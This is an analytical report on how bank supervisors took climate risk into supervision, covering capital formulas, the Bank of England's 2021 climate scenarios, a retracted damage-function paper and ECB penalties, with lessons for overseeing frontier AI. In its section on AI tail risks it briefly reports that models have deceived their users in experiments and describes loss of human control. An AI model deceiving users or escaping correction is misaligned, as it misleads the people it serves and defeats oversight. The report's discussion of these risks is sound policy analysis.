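# What climate risk's absorption into bank supervision suggests for frontier AI oversight

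## How bank supervision handles a new risk

Prudential supervision is public oversight meant to keep banks solvent and able to operate, which is separate from protecting customers or pursuing social goals. It developed to deal with bad loans and market losses. Since 2015, supervisors in many countries have added two less familiar risks, climate change and cyberattacks, with results that vary widely by risk and country. In 2026 they started to treat frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in much the same way. How far they can take this depends on how existing supervisory processes turn an outside danger into a demand on a particular bank.

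### Why banks have supervisors

Banks carry payments and turn savings into loans, so when they fail, people who never dealt with them are hurt too. *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (1997), from the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, gave this as the basic reason for supervision and called supervision a public good that the market may not fully provide.

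Banks also have an incentive to hold less capital. Capital is the money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Holding less of it frees resources for profitable investments, as the Basel Committee noted in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), but it also makes insolvency more likely. In a good year, it is hard to tell a bank with too little capital from a well-run one.

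In *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), the Basel Committee makes the safety and soundness of banks the primary objective of supervision, and any wider duty that a government adds has to rank below it. The Committee's *Introduction to the Core Principles* (2024) states that supervision "cannot, and should not, provide an assurance that banks will not fail".

Levonian (2024), in *What Should Bank Supervisors Do About Climate Risks?*, distinguishes regulation from supervision, two terms people often use interchangeably. Regulation means writing rules with the force of law, which a firm either meets or breaks. It works best when the rule-writer can specify the conditions in advance, such as a capital ratio above 8%. Supervision is the continuing, less formal contact between officials and a bank, in which the officials judge matters that no rule pins down, such as whether the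 managers are competent. When American examiners find a weakness, they begin by giving the board a written list of "matters requiring attention". If the bank does too little, they can move to a memorandum of understanding, then to a legal order to stop a practice, and they can impose fines.

Most bank supervision happens out of public view. Under the Basel Committee's principles, a supervisor has full access to a bank's board, staff and records, including records held by outside service providers. It may pass confidential information to another authority only for supervisory use. Officials therefore see far more than published reports contain, and outsiders have little means of checking how they use it. As a last resort, the supervisor can revoke a bank's licence. That threat works because only licensed firms may take deposits from the public. It works only within the supervisory perimeter,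 the set of firms over which a supervisor has legal powers.

Levonian prefers supervision to new rules for a risk that nobody yet understands well, because examiners can start at once with powers they already have. The best evidence for this is American guidance from 2011 on the risks of relying on financial models. The guidance was not binding, but according to Levonian it still made managing those risks a formal discipline across the industry. Levonian used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the two agencies that issued the guidance, so this assessment is not quite neutral. The weakness of the approach is that it depends entirely on the examiners, who need the right skills and protection from outside pressure.

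### The three pillars

The Basel rules on bank capital come in three parts. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. In countries that let banks use credit ratings, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* gives a loan to an unrated company a weight of 100% and a loan to a company rated AAA a weight of 20%. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets total capital at no less than 8% of risk-weighted assets. A bank therefore needs £8m of capital for a £100m loan to the unrated company and £1.6m for a £100m loan to the AAA company. The total must include common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the capital that absorbs losses best, equal to at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. A buffer of another 2.5% sits on top.

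Pillar 2 is firm-by-firm supervisory review. Suppose a bank lends mainly to hotels along one stretch of coast. The Pillar 1 formulas set capital requirements for each loan separately and don't account for the chance that one bad season could make all the hotels default. Under Pillar 2, the bank has to assess how much capital its whole business needs, including for this concentration. The supervisor reviews that assessment and can require more capital than the minimum. FSI's *Pillar 2 framework* (2019), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, lists concentrated lending, reputational risk and strategic risk among the things Pillar 1 does not fully capture. A new risk is easiest to bring into supervision through Pillar 2, because Pillar 2 relies on judgement and does not need an agreed formula.

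Pillar 3 is public disclosure. A large international bank must, for instance, publish its risk-weighted assets every quarter, using set definitions so that investors can compare it with other banks. FSI's *Pillar 3 framework* (2019) sets out the theory of market discipline, which is that investors who can see the risks will charge a riskier bank more for its funding. But supervisors need different information. Levonian points out that managing a risk takes more detailed data than investors want, and that some of it should stay private.

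### Expected loss and the one-in-a-thousand year

Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can estimate the average cost fairly well. The formula is

$$EL = PD \times LGD \times EAD$$

where EL is the expected loss, PD the probability that a borrower defaults within a year, LGD (loss given default) the share of the money the bank then fails to recover, and EAD (exposure at default) the amount outstanding at that point. Take £100m of one-year loans to large companies, with a 1% probability of default and a 40% loss when default happens. The expected loss is £400,000. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

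Capital is for the bad years. For banks that use their own risk estimates, the Basel Committee fixed the standard at 99.9% over one year, meaning that losses should exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years. For one-year loans, the capital required per pound lent is

$$K = LGD \times \left[ N\!\left( \frac{G(PD) + \sqrt{R}\; G(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}} \right) - PD \right]$$

Here N is the standard normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move with the economy. The N term is the default rate in a one-in-a-thousand bad year. With the Committee's value of R for large companies (about 0.19 at this level of risk), a default rate of 1% in ordinary conditions becomes roughly 14% in that year. Losses on the £100m are then about £5.6m. Subtracting the £400,000 that the bank has already covered leaves a capital requirement of about £5.2m.

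The once-in-a-thousand-years standard is less exact than it sounds. The Committee set the level high partly to absorb errors in banks' estimates and in the model, and partly because the capital it counted included Tier 2, which absorbs losses less well. The values of R come from records of past defaults, and the model has a single common factor driving losses, which the Committee interprets as the state of the global economy. The formula therefore has no obvious place for a danger with no default record, or for one that strikes many borrowers at once during a boom.

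Levonian expects climate change to add rather little to required capital, because capital standards typically cover only the next year, or the next three or four at most. The addition would be small even if the eventual damage were enormous. Capital standards also leave the most extreme losses uncovered by design. The Basel Committee considered the worst imaginable case, in which a bank loses its entire loan book in a year, and judged that holding capital against it would be economically inefficient.

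### Stress tests and exploratory scenarios

A stress test starts with a scenario and estimates what it would do to a bank. Suppose a bank has £14bn of capital and £100bn of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14%. If the supervisor's scenario is a deep recession in which the bank loses £5bn, its capital falls to £9bn and its ratio to 9%. (This holds risk-weighted assets constant; in a real recession they usually rise, which lowers the ratio further.) The supervisor then compares the 9% with a minimum. If all the capital is CET1 and the minimum is 4.5%, the bank clears it with £4.5bn to spare. If the bank had lost £10bn, its ratio would have fallen to 4%, and it would have had to explain where it would get more capital.

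The Bank of England ran a test of this kind in 2025 on seven banking groups that together do 75% of the UK banking system's lending. In the scenario, described in the Bank's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), UK output fell by 5% and house prices by 28%, with unemployment at 8.5% and the Bank's own interest rate at 8%. The groups' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5% to a low of 11%, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025), and no lender had to raise more capital. The minimum ratio for the test was 6.2%.

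Whether a bank passes depends partly on how severe the regulator makes the test. The consultancy Deloitte, which gives the 6.2% figure in *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST*, judged that changes to the method had made the 2025 test milder overall, with the ratio falling by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in the 2019 test. The Bank of England had said that it made the changes because a new accounting standard brings losses forward, and that they were consistent with an unchanged tolerance for risk. The Bank uses the results to inform the capital buffers it sets, but no formula turns a bank's result directly into its capital requirement.

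An exploratory scenario resembles a capital stress test, but supervisors run it to learn about a risk, with no pass mark and no direct effect on capital. The Bank of England uses these exercises for structural and emerging risks that have little to do with the financial cycle, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Bank of England Amends Approach to Stress Testing UK Banking System* (2024). The Bank's 2021 climate exercise was one of them. Its *Stress testing* page separately lists tests for operational disruption such as cyberattacks.

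Stress-testing a new risk requires a scenario that is severe but plausible, and choosing one takes at least a rough idea of the odds. Levonian argues that nobody has that for climate change, so supervisors do better to run many scenarios and see which features drive the losses. The argument seems at least as strong for AI. A drawback of this approach is that a bank that does badly in an exploratory scenario may not act on what it learns.

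### Risk drivers and risk categories

Supervisors sort a bank's risks into a few categories. Credit risk is the risk that borrowers fail to repay, and market risk is the risk that asset prices fall. Liquidity risk is the risk of running short of cash, and operational risk covers failures of systems, people and processes. The Basel Committee's *Climate-related risk drivers and their transmission channels* (2021) treats climate change as a risk driver, a cause that acts through these existing categories, rather than as a new category. For example, a flood adds to credit risk when it closes a borrower's shop, leaving the borrower unable to pay, and when it damages the building that the bank holds as security.

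Treating climate risk as a driver of existing risks was convenient for supervisors. Most of the authorities in an earlier Committee survey had no explicit mandate on climate risk, but they could act on it as a driver of credit risk, which they already supervised. The evidence for this approach was thinner than the Committee's confident conclusion suggests. The Committee found no sign that banks needed a new risk category, but it also admitted that little research had traced the effects of a climate event through to a bank's losses.

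AI also fits easily into the existing risk categories. If criminals use a model to break into a bank's payment system, that is operational risk; if AI ruins a borrower's line of business, that is credit risk. But treating a new risk as a driver of existing bank risks excludes harms that don't affect banks. If a flood destroys a village where no bank has lent, it doesn't affect any bank's books, so prudential supervision doesn't take it into account.

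### Two questions about AI

Because of that filter, whether supervisors can protect banks from AI is a separate question from whether they can protect society from AI developers. People often confuse the two, but a yes to the first does very little to settle the second.

Protecting banks from AI is ordinary prudential work, though it may be hard in practice. Protecting society from frontier developers, the companies that build frontier AI, is limited by both bank supervisors' mandate and their perimeter, the set of firms they supervise. Central bankers have been blunt about the limits of their mandate on climate. Levonian quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve: "We are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker.'" The European Central Bank has gone much further on climate, but its own Frank Elderson still said in 2022: "Do not expect us to act to regulate or enforce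 environmental policies." Frontier developers are outside the perimeter because a company that trains AI models takes no deposits and needs no banking licence, so a bank supervisor has no licence to revoke. If a developer supplies a bank, the supervisor may be able to see the developer's records, but only those relevant to that bank.

One indirect way to influence AI developers is to raise the capital that banks must hold against loans to them, which would make those loans more expensive. Levonian is wary of the same idea for carbon-heavy industry. Nobody knows how strongly capital requirements affect lending, and borrowers can turn to lenders outside the banking system. In the United States, banks supply less than a third of credit to the private sector. Higher capital requirements would also have little effect on a developer that raises its money from shareholders.

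The AI outcomes that worry people most are tail risks, meaning outcomes that are unlikely in any one year but extremely costly. (The Bank of England also calls its 2025 recession a tail risk, but these outcomes would lie much further out in the tail.) Four of them recur below, and the strength of the evidence for them differs considerably. Mass cyberattack has the longest record, since criminals and states already attack banks and their suppliers all the time, but how much AI adds is uncertain. Correlated failure of AI agents would happen if many firms handed their work to agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) built on the same few models, and those agents went wrong together. Something similar has happened in markets when traders with similar models all sold at once, but for AI agents the case rests more on that analogy than on experience.

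Help with weapons means that a model gives somebody the knowledge to build a weapon, such as a biological one, that they could not have built alone. The evidence comes mostly from tests of what models know and how much they help a novice, because nobody can run the real experiment. Loss of human control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. Researchers disagree about this risk more than about the other risks. In experiments, models have deceived their users, but inferring a permanent loss of control from that requires an argument about systems that do not yet exist. Any annual probability of it is a personal judgement.

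## The Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise and the scenarios behind it

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made the case for treating climate change as a financial risk on 29 September 2015. In a speech at the insurance market Lloyd's of London, *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (2015), he argued that the worst damage will come after the period for which banks, investors and officials plan. The costs fall on future generations, and he said in *A New Horizon* (2019) that the present one "has no direct incentives to fix" them. He warned that once climate change becomes a defining issue for financial stability, "it may already ...". By the time the losses show up in banks' accounts, the emissions that cause them are already in the air.

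Mark Carney named three ways climate change could harm financial firms, according to Mainstreaming Climate's *“Breaking the tragedy of the horizon” speech by Mark Carney*. Physical risk means losses from weather and warming, transition risk means losses from the shift to a low-carbon economy, and liability risk means losses from compensation claims by people who have suffered climate damage. He proposed measuring these risks early so that firms would start managing them.

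The argument is awkward for a bank supervisor because a bank that lends to an oil company for five years can stop lending long before the worst damage arrives. The long delay makes climate change hard for society to deal with, but it also makes it easier for any one bank to avoid the losses, at least while somebody else will take over the loans.

### From a speech to supervisory expectations

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued its first formal climate expectations in 2019. In Supervisory Statement 3/19, it told firms to build climate risk into their governance and risk management and to make a senior manager responsible for it. It followed up with a letter to chief executives in July 2020. The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) gives the end of 2021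 as the deadline for having these measures in place.

The PRA consulted on a replacement for its 2019 statement in April 2025 and published *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025) on 3 December. It replaced the whole of the 2019 statement with immediate effect, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA finalises updated supervisory expectations to manage climate-related risks* (2025). The final version made clearer that firms could fit their arrangements to their own circumstances. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) lists a stronger role for boards and senior managers among the PRA's proposals. The law firm BCLP, in *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), stressed that these were updated expectations and not new rules. Firms had six months before supervisors would ask to see where they fell short and what they planned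 to do about it.

Both statements are supervision rather than regulation, in Levonian's sense of the words.

### Three scenarios over thirty years

Between the two statements, the Bank ran its Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario, which it launched in June 2021. Seven banks and building societies took part: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. Together they accounted for about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. The largest life insurers also took part, as did several general insurers and ten Lloyd's of London syndicates. The Bank had never put banks and insurers through the same exploratory exercise, and it wanted to see how each would affect the other. For example, if an insurer stops covering a house against floods, the house becomes poorer security for a mortgage.

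The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) sets out three scenarios for 2021 to 2050, none of which is a forecast. In Early Action, governments tighten climate policy steadily from the start. In Late Action, they wait until 2031 and then act suddenly. In No Additional Action, they introduce no policies beyond those they already have. The carbon price in each scenario, given in dollars per tonne, represents all climate policy, including regulations and subsidies.

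| Scenario | Carbon price in 2050 (UK and EU) | Warming by 2050 | UK GDP in 2050 | Chinese GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Action | just under $900 | 1.8°C | −1.4% | −1.8% |
| Late Action | over $1,000 | 1.8°C | −4.6% | −5.3% |
| No Additional Action | about $30 | 3.3°C | −7.8% | −15.3% |

The GDP figures are differences from a hypothetical path with no climate risk at all.

Late Action most resembles an ordinary stress test. Carbon prices jump in 2031, companies have to abandon equipment that still works, and by 2033 UK output is about 8% below the hypothetical path. Unemployment peaks at 8.5% and house prices fall by 19%.

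The No Additional Action scenario reached 3.3°C of warming by 2050, which climate scientists do not expect even if governments do nothing more. The Bank took conditions that could arise between 2050 and 2080 and moved them into its thirty-year window. It also chose a temperature path at the 90th percentile of projected warming. Moving later conditions forward was a direct answer to Carney's problem, since it let a supervisor treat damage beyond the horizon as if it fell within it.

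### Estimating losses borrower by borrower

For banks, the exercise was almost entirely about credit risk. Each bank estimated how much it would lose over thirty years on the loans it held at the end of 2020, assuming its loan book did not change. A real bank would change its lending over that time, so the assumption probably raises the estimated losses. But it also makes the results easier to interpret, because they reflect the bank's current business rather than its plans.

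The Bank told each participant to assess at least its 100 largest corporate borrowers individually, wherever its exposure exceeded £10m. The participant had to work out how the scenario would affect each borrower's income, costs and operations, preferably after talking to the company. For smaller borrowers, it could use the Bank's output projections for 59 sectors of the UK economy. For mortgages, banks looked at the property's energy rating and, in the No Additional Action scenario, at flood risk by postcode district.

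A hypothetical cement maker emits 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and makes a profit of $60m. At $30 a tonne, its carbon bill is $15m. At $900, the bill would be $450m if the company had to pay the full price on every tonne and changed nothing. Whether it survives depends on how much of the cost it can pass on to builders and how fast it can cut emissions, and a bank has to guess at both. One analyst might put the probability of default at 5% and another at 50%. If the bank has lent the company £50m and would lose 40% of that in a default, its expected loss is £1m by the first estimate and £10m by the second.

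The Bank tried to limit optimism about companies' green plans. A bank could count a borrower's plan only if the borrower was already carrying it out and was highly likely to finish. Stated intentions and research projects that had yet to produce results didn't qualify. The Bank accepted that few plans would meet this standard.

### What the banks reported

Banks lost the most in the Late Action scenario. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) reports that climate risk more than doubled their loss rates in that scenario and added about £110bn to their losses over thirty years. Around 40% of that came in the first five years of the transition, or roughly £9bn a year across the seven firms. The Bank gave no sterling totals for the other two scenarios, but it reported that climate-related losses were 30% higher in Late Action than in Early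 Action, which implies about £85bn for Early Action. In No Additional Action, loss rates rose to just over 50% above normal.

The losses averaged about 10–15% of annual profits across banks, insurers and scenarios. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of the transition without much effect on their capital.

On these figures, banks lose less from 3.3°C of warming than from a badly timed carbon price. This is partly because banks lose most when incomes and house prices fall suddenly, as they do in Late Action, whereas in No Additional Action the economy keeps growing, only more slowly. But the ranking also owes a good deal to the exercise's method and to what the banks could not model. The exercise covers thirty years and ends while the damage is still building up, and banks assumed that insurance would absorb much of it. They were also worse at modelling physical risk than transition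 risk, and few of them looked at any hazard beyond inland floods and tropical cyclones. When the Bank's staff corrected for some of the gaps, corporate loss rates in No Additional Action came out 40% higher, enough to bring total losses to about the level of Late Action.

The seven banks' loss estimates also varied widely. About a fifth of their most significant corporate loans were to companies that had also borrowed from another participant, so the Bank could compare estimates for the same borrower. The highest estimates of a borrower's loss rate were on average around ten times the lowest. Some of the gap reflected differences in the loans, but much of it came from different views on whether the borrower would manage its transition. Across whole corporate loan books, the highest estimates were only about twice the lowest, presumably because errors on single companies partly cancel out.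 The £110bn figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Much of the damage falls on people other than the shareholders of banks and insurers, and the firms' responses protect the firms while leaving households worse off. In No Additional Action, life insurers' investments lose £200bn, of which about 90% passes to policyholders or is absorbed by other parts of the balance sheet. General insurers write most contracts for a single year, so they can raise prices as the risk grows, and their answers implied that about 7% of the UK households they cover could end up without insurance. Banks planned to cut back new lending on properties at risk of flooding. Just 10% of the postcode areas the Bank analysed accounted for 45% of the mortgage losses, and some owners there would be unable to move to a cheaper mortgage.

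### The second round, and the decision on capital

In February 2022 the Bank went back to the participants and asked what they would do if their competitors were all taking the same steps, and what they would do if losses were twice as large as they had projected. It also asked how they judged whether a customer's net-zero plan was credible.

The question about competitors produced the most useful answers. In the first round, banks had planned to reduce lending to carbon-heavy industries, assuming that customers could borrow elsewhere. Once they had to drop that assumption, they recognised that withdrawing credit might bankrupt smaller borrowers. With losses doubled, banks said they would move faster, but the amount of lending they wanted to shed hardly changed. The Bank described some answers as less coherent than others. Even so, a capital stress test of each bank separately could easily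 have missed the problem of all the banks withdrawing credit at once.

Before the exercise began, the Bank ruled out using the results to set capital requirements. The design would have made this difficult anyway. The exercise left out trading losses and did not project risk-weighted assets in detail, so it gave no firm basis for calculating a capital ratio. The Bank also let banks choose their own methods so that they would learn more. If the results had determined capital requirements, a bank with a cautious method would have had to hold more capital.

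The Bank also objected in principle to using capital rules to address the causes of climate change, which it saw as a job for governments, businesses and households. It left open whether those rules should change to protect banks from the consequences.

### How warming becomes lost output

The Bank built its scenarios on a set from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors that began in Paris in December 2017. By December 2025 the network had 147 members, although the American federal bank regulators had left earlier that year.

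The network's scenarios combine several models. A model such as REMIND-MAgPIE starts from a policy goal, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and calculates the energy mix, land use and carbon price that would achieve it. Climate models estimate the temperatures that the resulting emissions would cause. NiGEM, a model of the world economy, then produces figures a bank can use, such as GDP, unemployment and interest rates.

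Between the temperatures and the economy sits a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost output. A very simple one is

$$D = a\,T^2$$

where T is warming in degrees Celsius, D is the share of output lost and a is a number that somebody has to estimate. If a is 1%, then 1°C of warming costs 1% of output, 2°C costs 4% and 3°C costs 9%. Now take an economy that produces £100bn a year and would grow by 2% a year without climate damage. After thirty years it would produce about £181bn. With 3°C of warming it produces 9% less, about £165bn. The loss is large, but the economy is still 65% bigger than it is today. The network makes the same point about its own results: losses are relative to a world without climate change, and output grows from today's level in every scenario.

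Researchers estimate the real functions from records of past weather and economic output. The Bank's 2021 exercise drew on a 2020 function by Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz, which covered only changes in average temperature. The network was still using it in the scenarios it published before November 2024. For the 2024 scenarios, the network switched to a function by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Wenz, all at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). This function also covered swings in temperature, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain (NGFS 2024).

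It also allowed a climate shock to keep reducing growth for up to ten years. A shock that takes 0.2 percentage points off annual growth lowers output by 0.2% if the effect lasts one year and by about 2% if it lasts ten. Depending on the scenario, global GDP in 2050 was 2% to 5% lower than without climate change under the old function, and 7% to 15% lower under the new one. The network attributed most of this increase in estimated losses to the longer-lasting effect of shocks.

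### The Kotz paper and its retraction

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature* in April 2024. The paper drew wide attention for its estimate that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. Other papers had cited it 168 times by the time Retraction Watch reported its retraction in *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025).

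*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, and NGFS (2025) summarises both. One showed that the economic data for Uzbekistan contained errors and that leaving the country out changed the results. This can happen when a statistical model estimates climate damage from fluctuations in output. If bad data make a country's recorded output swing sharply, and the swings happen to coincide with unusual weather, the model counts them as climate damage.

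The other critique was that an analysis will look more certain than it should if it treats neighbouring regions as independent. Neighbouring regions share their weather and often their economic fortunes, so ten adjoining regions in one heatwave are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Solomon Hsiang, one of the critics, told *The New York Times* that a projected loss of 60% was "off the chart", a remark that the Washington Free Beacon's *Apocalypse Not* repeated. Christof Schötz, a Potsdam colleague of the paper's authors, told the *Times* that the paper could not be used for reliable projections.

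The authors revised their analysis that August. In a notice to users of its 2024 scenarios, the network said that the revision had "limited impacts on results" and that the new version still had to go through peer review. *Nature* then decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, the same day that the PRA issued its new climate expectations, and they plan to submit a new version, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported that the economic impact was smaller in the corrected analysis. Roger Pielke, a long-standing critic of this kind of climate economics, complained in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual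 Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that *Nature* had known of the flaws for more than 18 months.

The network kept its 2024 scenarios available and told users to bear the retraction in mind. It noted that the paper did not affect its short-term scenarios, its estimates of damage from individual extreme events, or most of its transition risk figures. It also set up an independent scientific advisory committee and promised a new method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

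The practical damage for supervisors looks fairly small. The 2021 exercise came three years before the paper. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists authorities that had used the network's scenarios, including the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan. All of them had used earlier versions. Later exercises may have used the 2024 set.

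The system had also become concentrated, which is more worrying. Few of the banks in the 2021 exercise had built their own climate models, and many relied on a small number of outside suppliers. The network's scenarios were meant to give everyone a common starting point, which makes results comparable but also means that one faulty paper can reach many users at once. The network's disclaimer leaves banks responsible for designing their own risk management, but a bank that cannot check its supplier's model cannot be expected to catch an error in a data series for Uzbekistan.

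World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* presents choosing a function with high losses as a precaution, suited to scenarios that ought to be severe but plausible. That is reasonable if the severity comes from the climate, but much less so if it comes from bad data. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* rightly points out that a dispute over the size of the damage does not remove the threat.

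### The missing tail

Some critics thought the Kotz estimates were far too high, but others think the network's models leave out the worst outcomes. Their main example is the tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly, as when an ice sheet starts to collapse. In a smooth formula like the one above, each extra degree does more damage than the last, but there is no threshold at which the damage jumps.

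The network has been open about this. When it presented an earlier set of scenarios, it acknowledged that tipping points were missing, as IPE reported. The 2024 overview again listed tipping points as missing, along with migration and simultaneous crises. The Bank likewise left mass migration and conflict out of No Additional Action. It said that these would probably bring further losses, and gave the difficulty of modelling them as one reason for choosing such a hot temperature path. The hot path makes the weather in the scenario extreme, but the economy still responds to it smoothly.

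Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, objects that the network's scenarios show strong growth even with high warming. It also questions whether the past is a good guide to a hotter world, since "a future hot Earth cannot trade with today's warm Earth". When a harvest fails in one country today, that country can buy food from another with normal weather. The historical records include the benefit of this trade, so using a function fitted to them means assuming that the same benefit will exist when every country is hotter.

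Choosing numbers to replace the current ones is much harder. A report summarised in Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* proposes using climate scientists' judgement and publishing ranges instead of single figures, with damage of 44–88% at 3°C as an example. Ranges would reflect the uncertainty more faithfully than single figures. But they rest on opinion about conditions that no modern economy has experienced, and the report acknowledges that more data alone will not remove the uncertainty. With damage at the top of that range, it would no longer make sense to ask how much capital a bank should hold against its mortgages.

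From the start, the Bank called the 2021 scenario a learning exercise that would make banks collect data they lacked, talk to their borrowers and find out what their models could not do. Its defence of the exercise therefore does not depend on the numbers being right. The results partly support this defence. Banks had put senior managers and committees in charge of climate risk, and the Bank could identify the missing data, such as the locations of corporate borrowers' buildings. General insurers that could adjust their suppliers' models to fit the scenario typically projected much higher losses than those that could not, so a firm with weak modelling was likely to be underestimating its risk.

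The Bank was assessing its own exercise, and nobody knows what banks would have done without it. Slow progress since then leaves room for doubt about its effect. Four years after the deadline for meeting the 2019 expectations, the PRA decided that firms needed a fuller set and gave them another six months to work out where they fell short.

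## The European Central Bank's path from climate guidance to fines

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, a little over a hundred groups that hold most of its banking assets. It began its climate work much as the Bank of England did, with written expectations and a scenario exercise. Within about five years, it had charged two banks a penalty for each day they were past a deadline for working out which climate risks mattered to them. It did not accuse either bank of lending too much to polluters.

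### Advice, self-assessment and a stress test

The ECB's *Guide on climate-related and environmental risks*, published in November 2020, set out thirteen expectations on strategy, governance, risk management and disclosure. The ECB expected banks to treat climate change as a driver of their existing risks and to run their own climate scenarios. The guide was not binding, but it gave supervisors an agenda for their regular talks with each bank.

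Early in 2021 the ECB asked banks to assess themselves against the guide and submit plans for closing the gaps. The 112 banks in the exercise judged about 90% of their practices to be only partly or not at all in line with the ECB's expectations. About half expected climate and environmental risks to have a material effect on them within three to five years. The ECB found weaknesses in the assessments of every bank that reported no material exposure.

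That finding helps explain why the first penalties concerned the materiality assessment, a bank's documented judgement of which risks are large enough to matter to it. A bank that has decided a risk is negligible has little reason to follow the rest of the guide.

In the first half of 2022 the ECB ran a climate stress test on 104 banks. All of them answered a questionnaire about how they tested for climate risk and reported how much of their income came from carbon-heavy industries. Only 41 had to project losses. Their short scenarios were three years in which carbon prices jump, a year of severe drought and heat, and a year of severe floods. Their three longer scenarios ran to 2050 and drew on the shared set from the NGFS.

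The 41 banks projected losses of about €70bn across the short scenarios, an average of €1.7bn each. The ECB warned that this greatly understated the risk. The projections covered only about a third of the banks' exposures, the scenarios left out the recession that might accompany such shocks, and banks often had to guess their borrowers' emissions. Like the Bank of England's £110bn, the €70bn is a rough figure that depends heavily on what the banks could model.

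The questionnaire was more useful. It showed that about 60% of the banks had no framework for climate stress testing, and only about 20% considered climate risk when deciding whether to grant a loan. Yet nearly two-thirds of the banks' income from corporate customers came from carbon-heavy industries, defined broadly to include much of manufacturing and transport.

The results had no direct effect on capital, but supervisors used them in the yearly review in which they score each bank and set its Pillar 2 capital requirement.

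### From deadlines to binding decisions

Later in 2022 the ECB finished a thematic review, which examines one subject across many banks. It covered 107 of the banks that the ECB supervises directly and 79 smaller ones supervised by national authorities. The ECB used the review to examine how banks operated day to day, after a stress test that had mainly covered what they could calculate. About 85% had at least basic practices in most areas, but 96% had blind spots in identifying their risks. For instance, a bank might have studied carbon prices carefully but ignored floods.

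On 2 November 2022 the ECB set banks three deadlines for meeting its expectations on climate and environmental risks. By March 2023 they had to classify those risks and assess them fully. By the end of 2023 they had to build them into governance, strategy and risk management, and by the end of 2024 they had to meet every remaining expectation, including using climate stress tests when judging their own capital needs. The ECB also sent each bank a letter listing its shortcomings and the dates for fixing them.

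When a bank missed its deadline, the ECB could issue a formal decision ordering it to complete the work by a new date or pay a penalty for each further day of delay. Unlike the guide, which described good practice for banks in general, a decision legally bound the bank it named. More than twenty banks received decisions after the first deadline, and most of these decisions included a penalty clause. The ECB (2026) calls these steps "progressively intrusive supervisory measures".

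The ECB did not need a climate law to do any of this. The formal notice of the second penalty, the ECB's *Overall amount of periodic penalty payments to be paid by Crédit Agricole* (2026), cites the 2013 regulation that made the ECB a bank supervisor, along with older rules on its power to impose sanctions. The gradual escalation probably made the penalties easier to defend, since by the end no bank could claim surprise, but it was slow. The first penalty came almost exactly five years after the guide.

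### The two penalties

The ECB (2025) announced the first penalty, against the Spanish bank ABANCA, and three months later announced a much larger one against Crédit Agricole, one of the biggest banks in Europe.

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| Deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
| Full days late | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty announced | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |
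| Total penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Average per day late | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |

When setting a penalty, the ECB considers how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and the bank's daily turnover. The two breaches were of the same kind and lasted about as long, so turnover probably explains most of the difference between the penalties. Neither penalty was large for the bank that paid it. Crédit Agricole S.A. made about €7.1bn of profit in 2024, so its penalty was roughly 0.1% of that year's profit.

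Newspapers called these payments fines, which is fair as shorthand, but they were periodic penalties. A periodic penalty builds up daily to make a bank comply and stops when it does, whereas a fine in the strict sense punishes a past breach. In these two cases, though, the banks learned the final amount about a year and a half after they had complied.

Crédit Agricole objected strongly. *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures* (2026) quotes the bank's statement: "This risk is immaterial at the Credit Agricole group level." The bank added that it had missed the deadline because answering in the detail requested had taken a great deal of work, and that its models already took climate risks into account.

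In its formal notice, the ECB called the breach material, although temporary, because it left the bank without an appropriate basis for identifying whether it faced material risks in the short, medium or long term. This finding did not depend on the size of the bank's exposure. The bank may be right that its exposure is small, but it could not know that before finishing the analysis.

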